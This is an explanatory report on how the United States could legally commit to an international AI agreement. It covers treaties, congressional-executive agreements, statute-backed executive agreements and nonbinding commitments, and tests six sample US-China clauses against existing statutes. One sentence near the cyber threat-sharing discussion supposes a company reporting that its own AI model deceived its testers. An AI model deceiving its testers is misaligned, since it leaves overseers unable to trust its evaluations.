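# How the United States could join an international AI agreement: legal routes and political prospects

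## Four ways the United States can make an international promise on AI

A US president can make an international promise about artificial intelligence in four ways. The president can sign a treaty and send it to the Senate, where two-thirds of the senators present must agree. The president can ask both houses of Congress to approve an agreement by passing an ordinary law. If existing laws give enough authority, the president can conclude a binding agreement without a new vote. The president can also make a political promise, which creates no legal duty and needs nobody's approval.

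Which of these routes is enough depends on the promise. Proposals from researchers and campaigners range from a hotline between Washington and Beijing to a worldwide limit on the computing power used to build an AI system. A hotline requires a few officials and a secure line, but a worldwide limit would outlaw something American companies now do openly, so someone would need the legal power to stop them.

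Most US international agreements never go through the two-thirds vote. Between 1939 and 1989, the federal government concluded 702 treaties and 11,698 other agreements, so about 94 percent bypassed the vote. In the first 50 years under the Constitution, it concluded 60 treaties and 27 other agreements. These figures come from a draft chapter on The ALI Adviser, a website of the American Law Institute, whose "Restatements" set out the state of US law. The Institute's members approved the draft at their 2026 meeting, and lawyers may now cite it as the Institute's position, according to the Institute's *The Foreign Relations Law of the United States (Phase II)*.

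### Two meanings of "treaty"

The word "treaty" has a broader meaning in international law than in US law. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 rulebook for such agreements, defines a treaty as an agreement between states under international law, regardless of how each state gave its consent. (The United States never ratified the Convention, but its courts and diplomats generally follow it.) Under Article II of the US Constitution, the president makes treaties with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. US lawyers usually reserve the word for agreements made this way and call every other binding agreement an executive agreement. *International Law and Agreements*, a guide for the Congressional Research Service (Mulligan 2023), notes that the Supreme Court departed from this usage in 1912 and 1982, when it read "treaty" in a statute to include executive agreements.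 The distinction makes no legal difference to a foreign government, because an executive agreement on AI would bind the United States internationally just as firmly as a treaty in the American sense.

### The four routes

The executive branch negotiates and signs a treaty, and the president then sends it to the Senate. If all 100 senators attend, 67 must vote yes, which is more seats than either party will hold from January 2027. The Senate can attach conditions, some of which change what the United States has to do, and the president cannot ratify the treaty without accepting them. Even after the Senate approves a treaty, it does not bind the United States until the president ratifies it.

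A treaty's effect on US law is more complicated. Some provisions are "self-executing", which means that courts apply them as they would a federal statute. If a self-executing provision and a statute conflict, the later one prevails. Other provisions don't have this force until Congress passes implementing legislation, which gives US agencies the powers and money to carry out the promise. Lower courts have held or suggested that spending, taxes and criminal penalties always need such legislation. After the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, Congress passed a separate act in 1998 to apply the ban to people and companies at home. So a president can win the votes of 67 senators and still need a majority in the House. If the House doesn't pass the legislation, the treaty still binds the United States internationally, and the country may be violating it.

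The Constitution has no provision on how to end a treaty. In the 19th century presidents and Congress usually ended treaties together, but during the 20th presidents came to do it alone. Members of Congress sued when Jimmy Carter ended the defense treaty with Taiwan, and in 1979 the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding who was right. In 2020 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind the executive branch but not the courts, concluded that only the president may withdraw from treaties and that Congress cannot require advance notice. In practice, then, a president can withdraw alone from a treaty that needed the approval of two-thirds of the Senate.

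A congressional-executive agreement is a binding agreement that Congress authorizes or approves by law. It needs a majority in each house and the president's signature, and the Senate normally needs 60 votes to end debate before it can vote on the law. The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) took this route, as did its successor, the agreement with Mexico and Canada that Congress approved in 2020. Congress has also used this route for arms control, approving the interim agreement with the Soviet Union on strategic weapons in 1972. One practical advantage over a treaty is that the law approving the agreement can also provide the money, powers and penalties needed to carry it out.

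Constitutional lawyers have long disagreed about whether this route can always replace a treaty. Laurence Tribe has argued that significant agreements must go to the Senate under Article II. John Yoo would let Congress approve agreements on matters within its own powers, such as foreign commerce, but would keep arms control for treaties. Bruce Ackerman and David Golove regard the two procedures as full alternatives. The courts have not settled the question. When opponents of NAFTA sued on the ground that it should have been a treaty, a federal appeals court called the choice a political question, which the elected branches must settle. The State Department lists eight factors to consider in making the choice, including the risk to the nation as a whole, past practice with similar agreements and what Congress prefers. None of them is decisive. There is little past practice for AI agreements,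 so a president could use the list to argue for more than one form.

A later president can probably also withdraw from a congressional-executive agreement without Congress, but Congress has more say over the terms because it can write an exit rule into the law. The 1948 act on joining the World Health Organization reserved a right to leave on one year's notice, and the Trump administration gave that notice when it announced a withdrawal in 2020. Where the law has no such rule, the Office of Legal Counsel holds that the president may withdraw without Congress's approval. It took that view of NAFTA in 2018. Critics replied that Congress had to consent because it controls foreign commerce, but no court ever ruled on the question because a new trade agreement replaced NAFTA. Leaving an agreement does not repeal the statute that implements it, which only another act of Congress can do. A company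 might therefore still be subject to a US testing or licensing law years after the United States had left the agreement.

A statute-anchored executive agreement is a binding agreement that the president concludes by relying on statutes already in force. Sometimes the statute explicitly authorizes such agreements, as the CLOUD Act of 2018 does for agreements with foreign governments on access to electronic data. Mulligan counts these as congressional-executive agreements because Congress authorized them, but the difference matters greatly to a president because Congress does not have to vote again. In other cases, the statute gives the executive branch power to act domestically but does not mention making international commitments to do so. The Obama administration defended its authority to join the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement partly on that basis.

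Defenders and critics of the practice disagree about whether the power to do something includes the power to promise it. Defenders think it does, provided the agreement requires no change in US law and Congress has not objected. Critics answer that the separation of powers requires a real source of authority for the promise itself, in the Constitution, a treaty or an act of Congress. The American Law Institute's draft accepts authority that is only implicit, and actual practice leans the same way. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), statutes are the authority that the State Department has cited most often for executive agreements in its published reports, and some of those statutes contain no express power to make agreements.

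Agencies carry out such an agreement with the powers they already have, so it does not let them make a company do anything they could not already require. A later president can normally end the agreement alone, unless the underlying statute limits how a president may do so.

A nonbinding commitment is a political promise between governments that creates no duty under international law and does not change US law. A well-known example is the Helsinki Accords of 1975, in which 35 countries made promises about borders, human rights and cooperation that had moral and political weight but no legal force. The executive branch holds that the president can make these promises without Congress, as part of representing the country abroad, but some in Congress have long disputed the extent of that power. A later president can drop such a promise at any time.

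The Case Act, a 1972 law that Congress expanded in 2022, requires the State Department to send Congress the text of executive agreements and important nonbinding instruments each month. The department must also cite the legal authority for each one.

### Agreements on the president's authority alone

One other kind of binding agreement, the sole executive agreement, looks tempting because it needs neither a vote nor a statute. It rests only on the president's own constitutional powers, such as command of the armed forces and recognition of foreign governments. The 1973 peace agreement that ended US participation in the Vietnam War was one. Recent examples include agreements with Italy and Estonia on protecting classified information and one with Ukraine that set up a reconstruction fund. The Congressional Research Service found that the State Department cited Article II alone for all of them.

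Those agreements mostly concern what governments do with their own soldiers, secrets and money. Sole executive agreements are a weaker basis for regulating private AI companies. The Supreme Court has upheld them chiefly where they settled financial claims between countries. In the leading case, from 1981, it relied on the fact that Congress had long tolerated that practice. In a 2008 case, it suggested that this reasoning might apply only in a narrow set of circumstances, and held that a president's memorandum could not force a state court to obey a treaty duty that Congress had never written into law. Lower courts have ranked sole executive agreements below conflicting federal statutes on matters that the Constitution gives to Congress, including commerce. An AI developer ordered to delay a product, or a data center owner told to admit foreign inspectors, could ask a judge which law required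 compliance, and the government would have a poor answer if it could cite only a sole executive agreement. Such an agreement could support talks between officials, but little that imposes duties on companies.

### A sample agreement

A sample agreement of six clauses shows how much the promises differ. The clauses are illustrative and come from actual proposals. The main source is the most detailed proposal so far, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. MIRI is a research group that expects catastrophe if anyone builds AI far beyond human ability with present methods, and its *Summary* (2026) presents the draft as one example of an agreement to prevent that. The draft puts the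 United States and China at the head of a coalition of countries, with a technical body to do the daily work. The sample agreement likewise has the United States on one side and China on the other.

1. Each side notifies the other of serious AI incidents. The government has to staff a secure line and decide quickly what to pass on, and companies have to tell the government when something goes badly wrong. Scher and colleagues list hotlines between US and Chinese officials among the steps that governments could take at once, and Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

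2. Each side gives notice of very large training runs, the long computations that produce a new AI model. Companies tell their government before they start, and the government informs the other side. This comes from an early stage of the path that Scher and colleagues sketch toward their full agreement. The full agreement is far stricter: companies would open their training code and data to review, and American and Chinese inspectors on the spot would both have to approve the run in writing.

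3. Developers test frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, before release. The government has to run or supervise the tests and agree with the other side on what they should cover. Companies have to give the testers access and wait for the results. In the MIRI draft the technical body may demand tests of newly trained models, though mainly to learn whether the limits on training are still low enough. The draft does not make release depend on them.

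4. Each side controls and tracks exports of AI chips. The government requires licenses for sales abroad (such rules are known as export controls) and keeps a record of where the chips go, while manufacturers and dealers apply for the licenses and report their customers. Under the MIRI draft a country would register its large groups of chips within 120 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, even at home. Sales to other members would normally go through, and sales to outsiders normally would not.

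5. Each side admits foreign inspectors to data centers. The government has to let a rival's officials in and have the power to make owners open the door. Companies have to live with the visits and with the risk to their trade secrets. The draft provides for permanent monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. It also allows surprise inspections of suspect sites at 24 hours' notice, at most 20 a year in any one country. These need the consent of every member of the coalition's executive council, which at first means the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself.

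6. Each side caps the compute, or processing power, that anyone may use in training. The government has to forbid larger runs and punish violations, and companies have to give up building the models that would need them. Scher and colleagues set the cap at 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Sixteen H100s would need two years to do that many; 100,000 of them would need less than three hours. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, on which Andrea Miotti worked, has a cap of this kind as its main provision.

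The cap in the MIRI draft would restrict developers immediately. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times the permitted computation, and by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the cap. Scher and colleagues deliberately chose a low number because better methods produce more capable models from the same computation every year. They describe their figures as best guesses for negotiators to revise. The sample agreement sets no number. A cap well above current practice would restrict companies much less for now, but the government would still need the power to enforce it.

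Unlike the sample agreement, the MIRI draft would also ban research that brings superhuman AI closer and permit sabotage and even military strikes, as a last resort, against anyone who tried to build it. Its designers do not think the milder clauses would be enough without the stricter ones. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mentions that governments might prefer to begin with smaller steps and advises against it. Yet the designers concede that the political will for the full agreement does not exist, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) repeated this when they published a version under the same title in conference proceedings in July 2026. They also expect that, in practice, separate agreements would cover different parts of their text. A US president could therefore use different legal routes for the six clauses,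 for example by starting a hotline as a nonbinding commitment while a cap waited for Congress.

An agreement can set its own exit terms. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing country would have to give up or disable its large groups of chips. Such terms govern when a country may leave under international law, but who in Washington may decide to leave depends on the route the United States used to join.

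| Route | Whose approval the president needs | Binding under international law? | Effect on US law | How a later president can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present | Yes | Self-executing parts rank with federal statutes; spending, taxes and crimes need a further law | Alone, by modern practice; the Supreme Court has not settled the point |
| Congressional-executive agreement | A majority in each house, normally with 60 senators to end debate | Yes | Ranks with federal statutes; the approving law can add powers, money and penalties | Alone, in the executive branch's view, unless the law restricts it; implementing legislation stays until Congress repeals it |
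| Statute-anchored executive agreement | No new vote, but existing statutes must support it | Yes | No new powers; agencies use those they have | Normally alone, within any limits in the statutes |
| Nonbinding commitment | Nobody's | No | None | Alone, at any time |

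## Which promises existing statutes can already support

A president can agree to any of the sample agreement's six clauses without a new vote in Congress only if existing law lets the president make that promise to a foreign government and lets a federal agency carry it out at home. For example, the Commerce Department can already stop a company from shipping AI chips abroad, but the president still needs authority to promise China that the department will do so.

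Existing law strongly supports promises on chip exports. It gives fair support to promises to give notice of incidents and large training runs, though one of the main statutes expires on December 11, 2026 unless Congress renews it. Under existing law, testing before release can go ahead only if the companies agree. Inspecting a data center against its owner's wishes, or capping the size of training runs, would almost certainly require a new law.

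### How courts judge a president's authority

The statutes a president would use for AI don't expressly authorize a binding agreement with China on AI, so a lawyer defending one would have to argue that Congress gave the power by implication. Congress has expressly authorized agreements on many other subjects. In 1792 it let the Postmaster General make arrangements with foreign post offices, and it has since authorized nuclear cooperation agreements under strict conditions. About 88 percent of US international agreements between 1946 and 1972 were based at least partly on a statute, according to a study cited on The ALI Adviser.

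Courts assess that argument under *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, in which the Supreme Court stopped Harry Truman from seizing steel mills in 1952, during the Korean War. Later courts adopted Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion as their guide. He argued that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the act, expressly or by implication. When Congress has been silent, the president's power is uncertain and depends on the circumstances. When the president acts against the will of Congress, he can use only the powers that the Constitution gives to him alone.

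The best precedent for implied authority is *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, the 1981 case on the agreement that freed the American hostages in Iran. Jimmy Carter had promised to end lawsuits by Americans against the Iranian government. A statute on economic emergencies let the president cancel court orders that tied up Iranian assets, but no statute specifically let him suspend the lawsuits. The Court upheld the suspension anyway, because Congress had long tolerated such settlements and had passed a 1949 law to implement them. *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements* (Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith, 2020) points out that the Court stressed how narrow the decision was. Congress has no comparable history of tolerating executive agreements on AI, so a lawyer could use the Court's reasoning but would have much less evidence to support it.

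George W. Bush tried to enforce an international duty through a memorandum to a state court. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court placed that attempt in the weakest of Jackson's three categories of presidential power. An agency that wanted to regulate an AI company would therefore have to cite a statute, not the agreement.

The Court is also wary of claims that old laws grant large powers. Under the "major questions doctrine", an agency that claims a power of extraordinary economic and political significance must show clear authorization from Congress. In February 2026, six justices held that Donald Trump's emergency tariffs were unlawful, but only John Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied on the doctrine, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026). Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson reached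 the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way. Brett Kavanaugh, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito dissented because they thought the authorization was clear.

Kavanaugh had also argued, in a 2025 case about telephone subsidies, that the doctrine has no place in national security and foreign policy. An AI company that sued over a training cap could not be sure that five justices would demand a clear statement from Congress. It might still win without a majority for the doctrine, as the companies that challenged the tariffs did. Courts also stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes in 2024.

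### Agreements that merely fit existing law

Some lawyers think a president needs less than implied permission, as long as the agreement is consistent with US law. *Executive Agreements Plus* (Bodansky and Spiro, 2016) describes agreements that Congress has supported without specifically authorizing them, and uses this idea to explain how Barack Obama could join the Paris climate agreement without a vote.

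Harold Koh, the State Department's chief lawyer under Obama, defended the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement in a similar way. The US Trade Representative had first suggested that the president could conclude it on his own constitutional authority. After Senator Ron Wyden and several law professors objected, Koh argued instead that Congress had called for international work against counterfeiting in a 2008 law, and that the United States could meet its new duties under existing law. A president who could show only that an agreement was consistent with existing law, without a similar statement from Congress, would have a weaker case.

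Hathaway and colleagues take a stricter view, arguing that not every law that gives power to the executive branch can fairly be read as permission to bind the country abroad. Two of them, Bradley and Goldsmith (2018), had already warned in *Presidential Control Over International Law* that presidents make many international obligations without specific approval from Congress, and sometimes when Congress would probably disagree. Their worry is reasonable here because federal law touches almost every subject. If an agreement only had to be consistent with existing law, a president could make binding agreements about almost anything.

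Past practice gives the defenders some support. Wirth (2021), in *Executive Agreements Relying on Implied Statutory Authority*, criticizes the tone of Bodansky and Spiro's article and some of its claims about the Obama administration, but agrees that the Paris Agreement was not the first of its kind. Earlier administrations had joined several environmental agreements, especially on air pollution, by relying on statutes that did not mention international agreements.

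The State Department's records show that it has been loose in citing legal authority for international agreements. Hathaway and colleagues sued to obtain 5,689 memos that the department had sent to Congress about agreements reported between 1989 and 2017. Fewer than half of the memos cited a clear and express power to conclude the agreement. Almost a fifth cited only laws that, in the researchers' judgment, gave no support. The Congressional Research Service found that the department has more recently justified an agreement with Canada on flood control in the Columbia River Basin by citing a law that only provided money.

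These figures show what presidents have done without being stopped, which is limited evidence of what is lawful. No court routinely reviews the legal basis of executive agreements, and few people have a reason to sue over an agreement on flood control. An AI agreement that restricted rich companies would get much closer scrutiny.

Careful wording can help keep a promise within existing law. Lawfare's *Is the Paris Agreement on Climate Change a Legitimate Exercise* argues that American negotiators kept the Paris text within the president's existing authority, partly by encouraging some actions instead of requiring them. Chang, in *International Executive Agreements on Climate Change*, found enough authority in existing treaties and statutes for agreements on joint research and on measuring, reporting and verifying emissions. In an AI agreement, too, existing law best supports promises to report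 and to study, apart from export controls. A clause committing each side to "use its existing legal powers" toward a goal is safer than one that promises to achieve it.

### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 provides the strongest statutory support for any part of the sample agreement. Its main powers, in sections 4812 and 4813 of title 50 of the US Code, let the president control exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department may list items, require licenses, attach conditions to those licenses, demand information from exporters and require notice before a shipment. Willful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

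The act fits clause 4, on controlling and tracking chip exports, almost exactly. It also favors coordination with other countries that control the same goods. Congress probably had friendly governments in mind, but the text gives the executive branch wide discretion over who can receive which goods. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the Trump administration licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 processors to China, which earlier policy had blocked. A president with this much discretion over licenses can plausibly make promises about how he will use it.

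The act has no expiry date, and most of the usual rules on court review of agency action do not apply to it. A company could still argue that the Commerce Department had violated the Constitution or exceeded its authority under the act, but that argument would be hard to win against a plain rule on chip shipments.

The act is much weaker inside the United States. It covers shipments abroad and transfers within foreign countries, so it would not support a rule like the one in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, which would require owners to report moving chips from Texas to Ohio. The act is also weak on rented computing, because the Commerce Department has long held that a company does not export a computer when it lets a foreign customer use it over the internet. The House passed a bill in 2024 to extend the act to remote access, but the Senate did not act on it before that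 Congress ended.

Under the act, revealing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States also counts as an export. This could complicate clause 5, because an American company might need an export license to show Chinese inspectors the inside of its data center. The government could grant one, but it would have to decide in advance what the inspectors may see.

Congress may soon add to these powers. A bill from Senator Tom Cotton would require advanced chips to include location tracking and exporters to report diverted or tampered chips. A House committee approved a similar bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. Another bill, from Senator Pete Ricketts, would press allied countries to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Republicans agreed to include the tracking and equipment measures in a package of amendments to the annual defense authorization bill, according to Roll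 Call, but the defense bill stalled until after the November elections. Trade groups whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google have asked Congress to leave the tracking measure out.

*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the House had passed its version of the defense bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. Industry groups were still lobbying over the defense bill's contents in early November. The tracking bill would give clause 4 an explicit basis for following chips after sale. Without it, the Commerce Department could try to get the same result by attaching conditions to individual licenses.

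A president can promise to track chips under existing law, but the Commerce Department's export office, which would do the tracking, is short of expert staff. In August 2026 two senators proposed smaller bills to strengthen enforcement. According to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026), the bills would let the office hire up to 25 outside specialists at a time. They would also double the time limit for bringing cases under the Export Control Reform Act to ten years, because smuggling often takes more than five to uncover.

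### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the law behind most US sanctions. To use it, the president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. Section 1702 of title 50 then lets him investigate, regulate or prohibit a wide range of dealings in property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. He may also require people to keep and hand over records of those dealings. The act is permanent, but each emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it.

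In its February 2026 tariff ruling, the Court held that the act's power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them. It left the act's other powers alone, and said a president might use them in "controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". Banning an American company from selling computing power to a Chinese military laboratory would still be an ordinary use of the act.

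The government would have more trouble with AI models themselves. Congress has excluded "information or informational materials", such as books, films and recordings, from the act, whatever their format or means of transmission. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exclusion when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on the video app TikTok. A developer could argue that a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are information too, especially if the developer publishes them for anyone to download. The exclusion doesn't protect some material whose export the government controls for other reasons, such as preventing the spread of weapons. There is no settled case law on whether the exclusion covers model weights, so the outcome is hard to predict. Chips are plainly goods, so the exclusion doesn't cover them.

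### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct parts of American industry for national defense. Section 705, the part most relevant to clauses 1 and 2, lets the government demand reports and records from any person, and inspect premises, when it needs to administer the act or to study whether American industry can meet defense needs. A person who willfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison, which would not deter a large AI company.

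Joe Biden used the act this way. His October 2023 executive order on AI required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a hundred times the cap in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft. The companies also had to report the results of their safety tests. Critics objected that a law about defense supplies was a poor basis for supervising the AI industry, but no court ruled on their objection. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule in 2024 but never finished it, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. A president could revive the requirement for clause 2, with Biden's order as an imperfect precedent.

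Collecting the notices is easier than passing them to Beijing. Section 705 protects confidential information from disclosure unless the president finds that withholding it would harm national defense. The Trade Secrets Act, a criminal law, forbids federal employees to reveal company secrets without legal authority. The government could probably share a short notice that an unnamed American company was about to start a training run above an agreed size, but it would need the company's consent or the president's finding to share a detailed description of the model.

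The expiry date is a more immediate problem. Congress has had to extend the act at least 53 times since 1950, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. It lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, and again in October and November 2025. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 then moved the expiry date to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

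A stopgap spending law has since extended the act to December 11, 2026 at the latest, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A*, a summary of the law. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported that the Senate passed the stopgap 90 to 6, the House passed it 370 to 48, and it took effect on September 2. Section 705 by its own terms continues for two years after the act ends, but the expiry clause covers most of the title that contains it. The government's legal position would be much stronger if Congress renewed the act.

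A House bill would extend the act to September 30, 2031, and the House Financial Services Committee approved it by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026. By mid-August the Senate had no matching bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A president who based a binding promise on section 705 this December would be relying on Congress to renew that power. If Congress let the power lapse, the agreement would still bind the country.

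Companies have a further worry about clause 1. A 2015 law protects them from lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks with the government, and that protection also runs out on December 11. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Even if Congress agrees, the law fits only part of the clause. It would help a company that reported that hackers had stolen a model, but it was not written for one that reported that its own model had deceived its testers.

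### AI research, testing and science agreements

Among the older statutes, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 comes closest to a general federal AI law. Section 9411 of title 15 of the U.S. Code set up a national program of AI research, due to end in January 2031. One of the program's aims is cooperation with "strategic allies" on research and assessment. This supports a president who wants to design tests with Britain or Japan. It gives little support for working with China, and a critic could cite the phrase to argue that Congress deliberately chose allies as partners.

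The same 2020 legislation gave AI duties to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. Section 278h-1 of title 15 tells the agency to support standards and a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The Biden administration set up the federal AI testing center inside the agency in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Officials created the center without a statute of its own, so it drew its authority from the agency's general research powers and AI duties. These allow it to test a model that a company hands over, but not to demand a model or delay a release, so the agreements it signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 were voluntary.

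Section 2656d of title 22, on foreign relations, makes the secretary of state responsible for overseeing major science and technology agreements. Section 1872 of title 42 separately lets the National Science Foundation cooperate internationally. Together with long practice, these laws give a solid basis for joint research and exchanges of methods, but they give no power over companies.

Since 2011, Congress has attached a condition to spending laws that bars the White House science office from using its money to work bilaterally with China unless a later law specifically allows it. The Justice Department concluded in 2011 that the condition was unconstitutional where it prevented the president from choosing his own diplomats. The simplest way around the dispute is to have the State or Commerce Department run the talks.

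Recent defense laws have added little to what the United States can promise under existing statutes. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 put limits on American investment in Chinese AI and chip companies into statute and required the Pentagon to set up a committee on the future of advanced AI. The investment rules could support a promise to limit investment. Neither provision authorizes an agency to test a private company's model or restrict its training.

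### The clauses sorted

The litigation-risk ratings in the table are judgments about how likely a company would be to win if it sued.

| Clause | Best existing basis | Gap | Litigation risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Incident notices | The president's diplomatic powers for the hotline; section 705 of the Defense Production Act for company reports | No general duty on companies to report AI incidents; limits on sharing their secrets | Low between governments; moderate if companies must report |
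| 2. Notice of large training runs | Section 705 | Expires on December 11, 2026 unless renewed; courts have never tested it for AI | Moderate |
| 3. Testing before release | The standards agency's research and AI duties | No power to demand a model or delay its release | Low if voluntary; high if compulsory |
| 4. Chip exports | Export Control Reform Act | Chips that stay in the United States; use of rented chips from abroad | Low |
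| 5. Foreign inspectors | Owners' consent; section 705 as a fallback | No clear power to admit foreign officials against an owner's wishes | Low with consent; high without |
| 6. Cap on training | IEEPA or the Defense Production Act, both by a stretched reading | No law that limits the size of a training run at home | Very high |

### Could inspections and a cap survive without a new law?

A president determined to carry out clause 5 could make a real argument that section 705 allows it. The section covers the inspection of premises and does not mention the nationality of those attending. An American official could lead the visit as part of a study of the AI industry, with a Chinese inspector observing. The Commerce Department could license whatever technology the inspector saw.

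Section 705 might not cover the visit, because it exists to help the government run the Defense Production Act and understand American industry, while the Chinese inspector would be there to check whether the United States was keeping its promises to China. The owner could also invoke the Fourth Amendment, which normally entitles a business to insist on a warrant or some other independent review before an inspection. When Congress wanted international inspectors to enter private chemical plants, it wrote rules on consent and warrants into the 1998 act that implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention. A judge would probably infer from those rules that such visits need their own statute.

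Most of these problems don't arise when a data center's owner consents to inspection. The president can open government-run data centers to inspectors, subject to secrecy rules. Federal agencies could also write inspection rights into new contracts for computing services, or into leases for data centers on federal land. A few companies own most of the computing power used for frontier models, so their consent would give inspectors access to most of it. But the United States could not safely promise access to every large data center, because a single owner's refusal would put it in violation.

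The best argument for clause 6 is that a cap on American training could remove a foreign threat. The president might find that China's most advanced AI endangers the United States, and that China will limit its training only if American companies do the same. Capping training at home would then be necessary to remove the danger abroad, much as Carter gave up Americans' lawsuits to free the hostages. IEEPA includes the power to prohibit, and a cap is not a tax, so the main reason for striking down the tariffs does not apply. Most large training runs also depend on foreign-made chips, and some developers have foreign investors, so a lawyer could present the cap as a rule about property with a foreign connection.

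This goes further than IEEPA allows. The statute covers dealings that involve a foreign interest, and an American company that trains a model in its own building, on chips it already owns, may have no such dealing. Buying a chip from Taiwan does not leave anyone in Taiwan with an interest in it today. *Dames & Moore* would not supply the missing authority either, since the Court called that decision "exceedingly narrow" in the tariff ruling. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett would also have good reason to ask why Congress never mentioned a power to limit an entire industry's research.

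The Defense Production Act is another possible route. Its first title lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense, so he might try to allocate computing power away from the largest training runs. To control the civilian market, however, he must find that the material is scarce and essential to defense, and that the government cannot meet its defense needs without serious disruption to civilian supply. A cap on training runs would be hard to justify on those grounds, because it would not send chips to the military and would leave companies free to use the same chips for smaller projects. The House bill would make it harder still by requiring a declared emergency or disaster before the president could use this part of the act. Congress also let the act's power to requisition property expire in 1953.

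A voluntary cap is more realistic. Section 708 of the act lets the president sponsor agreements among companies for defense purposes and gives participants a defense against antitrust claims. The act's expiry date does not apply to this section. Its wording, about preparedness and expanding production, fits poorly with an agreement to build less. A company that declined to join would also be free to keep training. Still, the section could support a temporary pause among the largest developers while Congress considered a law.

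Making a binding promise to enforce a cap without such a law would be a serious mistake. A company could ask for an injunction within days, as TikTok did in 2020, and the United States could not use its own courts' rulings to excuse breaking its promise to China. Some versions of the cap might also count as arms control, in which case a separate statute would require a treaty or an act of Congress. Under existing law, the president could safely promise only to ask American companies to stay below an agreed limit, to report any run above it that the government learned of, and to seek legislation for the rest.

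## Making a nonbinding commitment, and what it can carry

A promise to ask companies for restraint and to tell Beijing how they respond does not need legal force, so a president can make it as a nonbinding commitment. Everything Donald Trump and Xi Jinping settled on AI in 2026 appears to have been nonbinding. *Congress Can't Police the Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About* (Nixon 2026) quotes the law professors Curtis Bradley, Jack Goldsmith and Oona Hathaway as observing that most of the consequential agreements of the previous three administrations were nonbinding. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was probably one of them.

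### From talks to a published text

Negotiators need less clearance for a nonbinding text than for a binding one. The State Department's formal procedure for authorizing binding agreements, Circular 175, does not apply to political commitments. The department's lawyers still have good reason to check the draft, because careless wording can create a legal duty. In 1990 the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain signed the minutes of a meeting about their territorial dispute. Bahrain's minister later said he had never meant to make a binding agreement, but in 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the minutes were one because they listed commitments that both governments had accepted.

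To avoid creating a binding agreement by accident, the State Department's guidance on nonbinding documents advises drafters not to use words such as "shall" and "undertake". They write instead that "participants" (not "parties") "intend" to do something. A cautious draft also states that it creates no obligations under international law. A document's title does not determine whether it is binding. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their crisis hotline in 1963 through a "memorandum of understanding", a common title for nonbinding texts, but the United States published it among its binding agreements.

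The governments can then sign a memorandum or issue a joint statement, or each can publish its own account of what the leaders agreed, which diplomats call a readout. They have to agree on the wording of a joint text. Separate readouts are quicker, and each side can leave out what it doesn't like.

### What Congress gets to see

The last step is to tell Congress through the State Department's monthly reports under the Case Act. The reports go to the party leaders in both houses and the two foreign affairs committees, and must include every "qualifying non-binding instrument" that the government finalized in the previous month. The department must also publish most of these texts, generally within 120 days. Before the 2022 amendment, the department had to submit only binding agreements to Congress, within 60 days of their taking effect.

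A nonbinding text qualifies if it could reasonably have a significant impact on US foreign policy. According to the Congressional Research Service, the factors the State Department weighs include whether the text is important to relations with another country, affects the rights or responsibilities of Americans, or interests Congress or the public. At least two of these would apply to an AI understanding with China.

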